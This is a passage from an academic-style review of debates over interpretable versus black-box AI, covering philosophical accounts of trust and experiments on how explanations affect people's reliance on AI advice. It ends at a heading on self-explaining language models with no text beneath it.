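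All these examples use tables of facts that already mean something to people, such as age, debt or past arrests. The claim is much weaker for photographs, X-rays and sound recordings. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about pixels would be useless, and Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in accuracy here. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of the training pictures, and these are about as accurate as ordinary networks. One labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. However, a person can see that the network rated two heads as similar but not why, because the network calculates similarity from features nobody can read.

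The trade-off can also change over time. By 2015, for instance, choosing a readable model no longer reduced accuracy in predicting pneumonia deaths. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model. It notes that the field developed around tasks such as recognizing handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where mistakes have minor consequences.

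Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A milder rule would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Organizations could get around this rule by putting little effort into the readable model. Rudin says researchers already do much the same when they compare their own new methods with older ones.

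### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilizes mood. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent a recurrence, until trials showed the theory was false.

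London therefore puts testing ahead of explanation. A less accurate model misses more illness, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, mention a study that suggests some public support for this view. Members of citizens' juries were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

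London argues that regulators should approve a black box only for tasks at which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. On this view, the only mistake in the pneumonia case would have been using the model for a question on which nobody had tested it. London adds that a readable model may make this mistake more tempting, because doctors can easily take its correlations for causes.

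The Swedish mammography trial is close to what London has in mind, because a health service can learn from it whether the system helps without knowing why an image scored 10. But most of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared had not been tested for their effect on patients' outcomes, according to AuntMinnie. London's argument supports using black boxes that have passed demanding trials, so it does not currently support using most of those on sale.

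### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give a more general defence of opaque systems. They wrote about the computer simulations scientists use to study things like the climate. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had argued, in words that Durán quotes, that "no human can examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind a simulation. Nobody can check billions of calculations line by line, as a mathematician can check a proof.

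Durán and Formanek reply that people can be justified in trusting a system's results without understanding how it works. They borrow from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people are justified in believing what they see in good light, though few could explain how the eye works. Similarly, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability includes formal checks of the software, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, the record of similar simulations, and experts' judgement.

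In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the idea to medical AI. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), they object to explaining a black box with a simpler model because the black box remains opaque. Their statements about transparency are not always consistent. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, quote one passage that calls it "not always necessary" and another that calls it necessary but insufficient. In a later chapter, Durán presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency for algorithms in general.

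A process can be reliable without anyone knowing it, but that would do little to reassure a hospital. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that the people responsible for a system cannot just assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. They need evidence, and the quality of that evidence depends on how closely the tests resemble later use.

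### When the data change

Unlike an aspirin tablet, which contains the same drug in every hospital, a classifier can be more or less accurate depending on the X-ray machine. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images to show the type of machine used.

An invented example shows how this could make a test misleading. A hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. It uses portable machines mainly for people too ill to leave their beds, including 180 of the patients with pneumonia and 80 of the others. A program that diagnoses pneumonia only by finding the word "portable" is right about 900 patients, and it will also be 90% accurate on further records from the same hospital. A second hospital, where 200 in 1,000 patients also have pneumonia, uses portable machines for everyone, so the program flags every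 patient and is 20% accurate.

A reliabilist can reply that the program was never a reliable way to detect pneumonia, and that tests at several hospitals would have shown this. But the tests would have shown it only if those hospitals happened to use their machines differently. Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to reliabilism, known as the generality problem. They argue that a process has no single degree of reliability, because its reliability depends on how broadly one describes it. For example, one can correctly describe what the program does as "reading X-rays at the first hospital" or as "reading X-rays".

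Looking inside the program would have revealed the problem at once. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the real network's use of the word. But a hospital that knows a network uses the word still needs more testing to learn how many patients it will misdiagnose. Readable models and explanations are most useful for deciding what to test. They can also give people reason to doubt a model when no test on existing records would, as with asthma and pneumonia.

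Secrecy makes such failures harder to learn from. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality estimates from a private company, BreezoMeter. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin blames the use of a secret model when a well-tested public index was available. The case shows that a model can fail badly in unusual conditions, but outsiders never learned what went wrong, so they cannot tell whether a readable model would have avoided the error.

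### Accuracy and patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues accept that hospitals may sometimes use black boxes, but deny that the most accurate system is always best for patients. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. The three philosophers cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, after people have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

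Suppose that doctors alone are right in 85% of cases. They follow a black box that is 95% accurate in only half of cases, but a readable model that is 92% accurate in nine cases out of ten. If the choice to follow has nothing to do with who is right, the results are

- with the black box, 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90%
- with the readable model, 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%.

The less accurate model leads to better decisions here. But if doctors followed the black box in 70% of cases, 92% of decisions would be correct, and the black box would be the better choice. The argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, which Hatherley and colleagues do not measure. They show that London cannot assume that extra accuracy helps patients, but not that readable models usually help them more.

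Doctors also want different things from a system. In one study the three describe, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. For the second group, the system's reasons for choosing an area could matter more than its accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues are skeptical of post-hoc explanations. A highlighted region on a scan shows what influenced the result, but gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change their mind. The doctor needs a justification, a reason to think the diagnosis is right. An accurate explanation of how the program reached its diagnosis is not enough, because the diagnosis could still be wrong.

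The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for interpretability in 2020. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, which they could often pursue directly. ProPublica's work supports this, since its journalists found the unequal error rates without seeing the formula. Krishnan's argument is weaker when someone is owed the explanation itself. CK, who was refused a phone contract, wanted to know how the credit agency had judged her, and she could not have learned this from statistics about its other customers.

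### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it comes from a model's real ability to keep its "contract" with the user. They describe two routes to warranted trust, which they call intrinsic and extrinsic trust, and Rudin and London can be seen as defending different routes.

Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its outputs and find that this fits their own idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree for a specialist task may therefore not produce intrinsic trust in a lay person, who can follow every branch but does not know which ones make sense. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It can rest on test results, experience of the model in use or an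 expert's opinion.

Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The evaluation justifies that trust only if the test data represent the cases the model will be used on, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the measure matches the contract. In the invented pneumonia example, the test data represented the patients at one hospital but not at the other. A test of overall accuracy cannot show whether a model meets a contract to treat two groups of patients alike.

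Jacovi and colleagues also explain how interpretability can help with a model that looks useless. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of those with short ones. If the groups are the same size, its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns of the pattern can follow the model for the first group and do the opposite for the second, and be right 90% of the time. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means knowing which of its answers are likely to be correct, and its overall accuracy does not show this.

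Explanations can also produce warranted distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues consider just as valuable when a model cannot keep its contract. But explanations can break contracts of their own. In *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2022) want developers to state where people can and cannot trust an algorithm, and the title extends that concern to explanations.

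Ferrario and Loi point out a gap in the causal test. A model's trustworthiness may cause someone's trust without setting it at the right level. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and a doctor's trust falls only from "complete" to "nearly complete", the trust has responded to the change and so is partly warranted, but it is still far too high. In Lee and See's terms, it has poor resolution.

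### Explanations as a form of checking

Ferrario and Loi use a different idea of trust, in which trusting someone fully means believing that they are trustworthy and therefore relying on them with little or no monitoring. A manager who checks every figure in an analyst's report does not trust the analyst very much. Ferrario and Loi sort doctors by how much they check an AI system's results and whether they have good grounds for thinking it trustworthy.

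| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds | An experienced user who has studied the system's errors | A careful doctor who thinks the system works well under supervision |
| No good grounds | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used the system |

Ferrario and Loi want explanations to produce a kind of trust that only the experienced user has. An explanation increases trust in this sense if it gives the doctor good reason to believe the system is trustworthy and the doctor checks it less because of that belief.

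Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations let a doctor monitor an AI system less. Reading an explanation of each result is a way of checking it, so a doctor who relies on explanations is monitoring the system more. Explanations may help engineers find and remove faults before a hospital buys the system, but tests can then measure the improved system's reliability directly. Ferrario and Loi think it would be a mistake to check an explainable system less than an unexplained one that has succeeded in more tests on more varied cases.

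Patients are in a different position because they have to trust the doctor and the AI system together. In Ferrario and Loi's example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with the dermatologist's experience. An explanation shows that the system's answer depended on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules the system. If explanations help doctors catch such errors, they make the pair more reliable. This gives patients a reason to trust the pair, and the public can trust the use of AI partly because doctors do not trust the system completely.

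But a poor explanation can mislead the dermatologist. Some saliency methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, and a doctor who relied on such a map could reject a correct diagnosis as easily as a wrong one.

Ferrario and Loi also suggest that patients can take explanations as a sign of reliability, because nobody has enough data on how well a given doctor works with a given system. Trials such as the Swedish one partly fill this gap, but they measure average results across many radiologists, which may not apply to the one who reads a particular woman's mammogram.

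### Trust in AI or in the people behind it

In 2020, the ethicist Mark Ryan argued that AI systems cannot be trusted and that calling them trustworthy does harm, contrary to what all the accounts above assume. Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the other party will perform. On the affective account, the other party must also care about the person who trusts them, and on the normative account they must be answerable for what they do. AI systems satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan considers a description of reliance rather than trust. Ryan warns that talk of trustworthy AI treats machines as if they were people and diverts responsibility from those who build and use them.

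Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because users attribute intentions to AI systems. This describes users' attitudes correctly but does not answer Ryan, who objects that users are wrong to see machines this way.

A better answer is to place trust in people. If someone trusts a model because they trust its developer, Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust between people by proxy and leave it out of their definitions. They expect a developer's incentives to matter. For instance, people who face discrimination may have more reason to trust tools made by teams that represent them. Developers can meet Ryan's conditions, because they can care about patients and answer for mistakes.

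Developers may not have to answer for mistakes. Rudin writes that a prisoner can serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. If so, defendants have little reason to trust the company, however well its score performs on average.

People can also trust institutions. Most airline passengers know nothing about an aircraft's software and rely on regulators, maintenance crews and accident investigators to keep the aircraft safe. *Social Explainability of AI* treats people and institutions as parts of an AI system, and studies whether explanations that describe those institutions, but not how the model works, give users a basis for trust.

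Scientists routinely use colleagues' results that they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust in someone who can be held to account. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds this view hard to reconcile with existing accounts of opaque AI, including Durán and Formanek's. A scientist can answer for choosing a well-tested program, but no colleague can answer for an error the program makes that nobody could have traced.

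The dispute has continued since 2024. The abstract of an August 2025 talk at the University of Sydney, *Trust, Explainability and AI*, still calls it a common claim that trust in AI requires explainability, and suggests that the answer depends on which notion of trust is meant. In a survey from the same year, Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an extra factor. On this account, transparency and computational reliabilism are rival ways to show that a system is fit to rely on, while philosophers such as Ryan and his critics disagree about the extra factor. This distinction is useful because a system could pass every test of reliability without settling whether anyone should trust it in Ryan's sense.

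In March 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues criticized research on trustworthiness for focusing on technical qualities such as accuracy and robustness at the expense of the society in which people use AI. They call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. The contracts that Jacovi and colleagues describe are also contested and shaped by those with power. A court may want a risk score to predict arrests, and a company may deliver one that does so reliably. A defendant might object that arrests are a poor measure of crime, but has no say in what the score is supposed to predict.

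## Experiments on explanations, trust and reliance, 2018 to 2026

The dispute over interpretability depends partly on how people behave. Rudin argues that people can find a model's mistakes more easily if they can read the model, and Hatherley and colleagues suspect that doctors ignore systems they do not understand. Since 2018, researchers have tested such claims by giving people a task, a program's advice and sometimes an explanation. The results depend a good deal on whether the researchers measured what people thought of the program or what they did with its advice.

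### Trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire. The most common one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), was made for automated systems in general. They asked university students how closely various words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. They then used cluster analysis to sort words with similar ratings into 12 groups, and built the questionnaire from these. Benk and colleagues point out that Jian's team did not validate the questionnaire by checking that the answers measure trust.

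The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. In recent versions, one of the trust statements is "I am confident in the AI". In Jian's data, trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so the team treated them as two ends of one scale. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and averaged all 12.

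Scharowski and colleagues tested a questionnaire that measures trust and distrust in AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Scores differed clearly between the good and bad systems. The good chatbot got an average trust score of 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while their distrust scores were 2.31 and 4.81.

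Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale, which fitted poorly. The correlation between the two was −0.70, well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust. Suppose a user trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its references, and averages 5 on both sets of statements. Reversing the distrust ratings and combining the two sets gives an overall score of about 4.2. A user with no opinion who picks the midpoint every time gets 4.0, so the overall score barely distinguishes two users with very different views.

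The case for two scales is good but not settled. Scharowski and colleagues concede that the same pattern could have appeared because people answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject. Even with two scales, one of their three main measures of fit missed its target. However, a 2008 test of the questionnaire, described in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), also separated trust from distrust. Older studies that report only the combined score are hard to interpret either way.

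### Measures of behaviour

Researchers measure reliance by recording people's decisions. The simplest measure is the agreement percentage, the share of a person's final answers that match the program's. It overstates reliance when the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch percentage avoids this by counting only cases where the person and the program disagree at first. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the program's answer.

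When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers often use the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the program's and u₂ is the person's final one. Someone who first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25.

Attitudes predict these behaviours only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment on advice from language models in which people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A company that surveys its users about trust would therefore learn rather little about how much they rely on its product.

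### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Someone who accepts every piece of advice has a switch percentage of 100%, but relies on the program too much if some of the advice is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios that take correctness into account. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both ratios leave out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the program or on themselves.

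Take an invented participant who answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a program's help.

| Participant's first answer | Program's advice | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The participant alone would get 70 right, and the program 80. Suppose the participant never changes an answer that the program agrees with. In the 20 cases where only the program is right, the participant switches 12 times, so relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%. In the 10 cases where only the participant is right, they keep their answer 7 times, so relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. The next table compares this discerning participant with one who tosses a coin at every disagreement and one who always follows the program.

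| | Discerning | Tosses a coin | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Switch percentage | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Final answers right | 79 | 75 | 80 |

The discerning participant and the coin tosser switch equally often, so the switch percentage cannot distinguish them. The participant who follows blindly gets the most answers right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the program together do better than either would alone, which here means more than 80 right answers. With a self-reliance of 70%, the discerning participant would have to accept right advice in at least 14 of the 20 cases. A person can have good judgement about a program's advice without meeting this demanding standard.

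Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. For half the participants, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the program.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
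| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust score (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting increased correct switching, with borderline statistical significance, but made no significant difference to self-reliance. The group without explanations gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time, and a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time (100% minus 71.9%). These similar rates suggest that people were mostly reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues take the group's high self-reliance as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. With explanations, the two rates were 39% and 31%, so people seem to have become a little better at telling good advice from bad. Trust scores hardly differed between the groups, so a questionnaire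 alone would have shown no effect.

In other experiments with these ratios, explanations improved one but worsened the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people switched correctly more often when explanations contained examples than when they showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores helped them resist wrong advice, but also made them reject more right advice.

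### Stated accuracy and confidence scores

In 2019, Ming Yin and two colleagues studied how a model's accuracy, a simpler kind of information than an explanation, affects lay people's trust. Both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy participants observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what participants observed. The team also measured how often people switched to the model's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction".

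A confidence score is a program's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right, so it can show people which predictions to doubt, unlike an overall accuracy figure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such scores on 72 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 profiles from the 1994 US census and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own guess and the program's, gaining five cents for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Half of them were shown how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

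People who saw the program's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often whatever the program's confidence. The scores therefore produced better calibrated trust, even among participants who had to decide whether to let the program guess for them without seeing its prediction.

Yet the final answers were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the program 75%. When the program's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so switching gained them little. When its confidence was low, the profile was usually hard for people too, and their guesses were no better than the program's. Calibrated trust improves decisions only if people have useful knowledge about the cases where the program is likely to be wrong. A radiologist who remembers a patient's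 earlier scans may have such knowledge, but someone guessing strangers' incomes does not.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence scores with bar charts of Shapley values. The charts had no visible effect on when people switched, and accuracy did not improve. But only nine people saw the charts, and the two comparison groups were similarly small, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The paper is nevertheless among the ten most cited studies in Benk and colleagues' collection.

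### Clear models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. They tested a model that people could read directly, with no need for a post-hoc explanation. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a formula that added up amounts for each apartment's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

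The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants began by guessing what the model would predict. People who could see the two-fact formula guessed most accurately, so it was the most interpretable version by Lipton's standard of simulatability. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-fact black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were and doing so would have improved their estimates.

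The last apartment was chosen because the formula priced it much too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The numbers in a visible formula may have distracted people from the odd apartment. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could read the formula guessed more accurately, and therefore higher.

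The third experiment changed the order by having participants estimate the price of every apartment before they saw the model. This time, people who saw the formula did no worse on the trap than the others. The weight of advice, also measured in this experiment, did not differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. It also made no difference whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a "human expert".

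In the fourth experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. People who saw the formula still missed more of the error, so anchoring cannot fully explain the effect. Some participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference, which fits the idea that the formula had distracted people. Such a warning is easy to add, but it works only if the designers can recognize unusual cases in advance.

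These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which doctors read a model and found that it rated asthma as protective. Those doctors were looking for faults in the model and had time to think about each graph, while the participants in the apartment experiment were looking at one apartment after another and had to enter a price.

### Explanations and joint accuracy

Several early studies concluded that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the programs in these studies were nearly always much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the program alone 87%, and people with the program's help 75%. When the gap is this large, anything that persuades people to follow the program will improve their answers, but using the program alone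 would be more accurate still.

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test of whether explanations help people notice a program's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and chose questions on which the program was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam.

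| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Program alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Significant gain from explanations | No | No | No |

Participants earned a bonus for each right answer. For the reviews, they earned an extra 50 cents if they got more than 90% right and a dollar if they got more than 95%. They could not reach either threshold by copying the program, which was right 84% of the time.

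One group saw only the program's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw explanations, such as words that LIME highlighted in the reviews. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate in the main experiment. Seeing the program's answer and confidence score raised this to 89%, which was better than either the people or the program did alone. Adding highlighted words for the program's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

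Two opposite effects cancelled out in the average. For beer reviews and law questions, highlighting or arguing for the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law questions show why. No program at the time could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Participants who read a sensible argument for a wrong answer could not easily tell that it was only an argument. An explanation that can accompany any answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

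Bansal and colleagues also tried adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for two answers whenever the program was unsure. People then agreed with the program less often in uncertain cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of participants rated the program's help as useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by a researcher, compared with 57% when it came with only a confidence score.

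*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same. In its experiment, people received advice from an AI that combined several types of data, either as one verdict or broken down by type. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single verdict and 3.8 for the broken-down advice. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The explanations made people follow the advice more, and this effect was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, following its advice more often raises appropriate reliance even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

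### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which is meant to keep people from accepting explanations without examining them. The program is designed so that people have to reason about a case before they accept its advice, for example by giving their own answer first. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations.

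The experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore end up with the one that led to more mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the designs that improved performance. In a hospital, such a design might mainly help doctors who were already inclined to question the program.

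*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw any advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, but asking for it also makes people think. In the apartment experiments, the harm from clear models disappeared when participants gave their own estimates first. Results from these studies may therefore understate how much people rely on a program at work, where its advice often appears on the screen together with the case.

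### Combined results

Researchers can deal with conflicting experiments by doing a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites one that found no significant difference in performance between people who had a program's help with explanations and those who had it without.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues published a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, whether or not the AI's output came with an explanation. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

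This is compatible with the finding by Bansal and colleagues that people and the program did better together than either did alone, because Bansal's team had deliberately chosen questions on which the two were about equally good. When a program is much more accurate than a person, most of the person's decisions to overrule it will be mistakes, which is why the invented participant who always followed the program did best. Keeping a person in charge may still be right for other reasons, such as having someone who can answer for the decision, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to make decisions more accurate.

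An average effect of about zero can also hide useful methods. Raees and Papangelis compared the changes researchers made to the advice or the task in their 22 studies. They classed the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Cognitive forcing and a second opinion were among the methods that helped. Harder tasks made reliance worse. Examples, highlighted features and displays of the program's uncertainty had no clear effect, although they most resemble the explanations companies already provide.

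### Who took part and what they risked

The most common objection to these experiments is that they relied mostly on lay people or crowd workers, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A radiologist can often tell when an explanation highlights an irrelevant region of an X-ray, which someone who has never studied X-rays cannot do, so experiments with crowd workers could miss a benefit for experts. About a third of the studies also used a simulated AI system instead of a real one, which let researchers control its mistakes but may have made them unlike those of real systems.

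The stakes were also low. A right answer was worth seven cents more than a wrong one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and participants in the apartment experiments were paid the same however badly they guessed. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people can trust only when they have something at risk. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on a program when more depends on the answer, so these experiments may exaggerate how readily a doctor or a judge would accept bad advice.

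Most of the tasks were also short. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 13 minutes on the reviews, and Zhang's about half an hour. Sessions this short can't show whether people who use a program every day for a year learn where it fails or stop checking it. Participants in both studies also found out after each answer whether it was right, while radiologists seldom get feedback so quickly.

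The final objection is that most participants probably came from rich Western countries. Benk and colleagues trace 80.5% of the studies in their collection to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. They based this figure on where the corresponding authors worked, which is only a rough guide to where the participants lived. But Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Scharowski each recruited only people in the United States.

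Trust may have a different structure in different countries. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a questionnaire based on Lee and See's three grounds for trust. Answers from people who had used a product fitted all three, but answers about initial trust fitted only two dimensions. It is hard to say how much of this difference is cultural without an identical test in another country, since people anywhere may have vaguer opinions about a product they have not tried.

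These objections affect how far the results apply to hospitals, banks and courts. High stakes might make people there more careful than participants were in the experiments, but slow feedback might make them less able to spot errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim's strictest test, in which experts do their real work with and without explanations, would resolve most of these objections.

### When explanations helped

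Explanations improved people's answers most reliably when the program was far more accurate than the people using it. Zhang and colleagues re-examined a study of fake reviews in which explanations had seemed to help, and noticed that people had become more willing to accept the program's answers, whether right or wrong. This indiscriminate trust improved people's answers because the program was right 87% of the time, but it would have served them poorly with a worse program.

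Explanations have also helped when a model had a fault that people could easily recognize. After students saw from LIME's explanations that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow in the background, fewer of them trusted it. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own income model, whose logic had no obvious flaw. Its wrong predictions came from ordinary uncertainty, and the bar chart for a wrong prediction looked about as reasonable as the chart for a right one. Explanations may therefore be better at revealing that a whole model is faulty than at showing which predictions of a fairly good model are wrong.

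People also need to be able to judge the case for themselves. Most people could correctly classify the book reviews used in Bansal and colleagues' study without help. When the program was wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer improved accuracy on these reviews by about 5% but reduced it on beer reviews and law questions. More participants reported ignoring the program's help on the book reviews than on the other tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the program make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, the highlighting may have contributed little to the improvement.

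In the apartment experiments, the researchers benefited most from the clear model. Its formula distracted people who were pricing apartments, but the researchers could see from it that the model would add $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. They used this weakness to design a test case that the model would get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that finding such a weakness in a black box would have taken much more work.

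## Language models that explain themselves, 2023 to 2026

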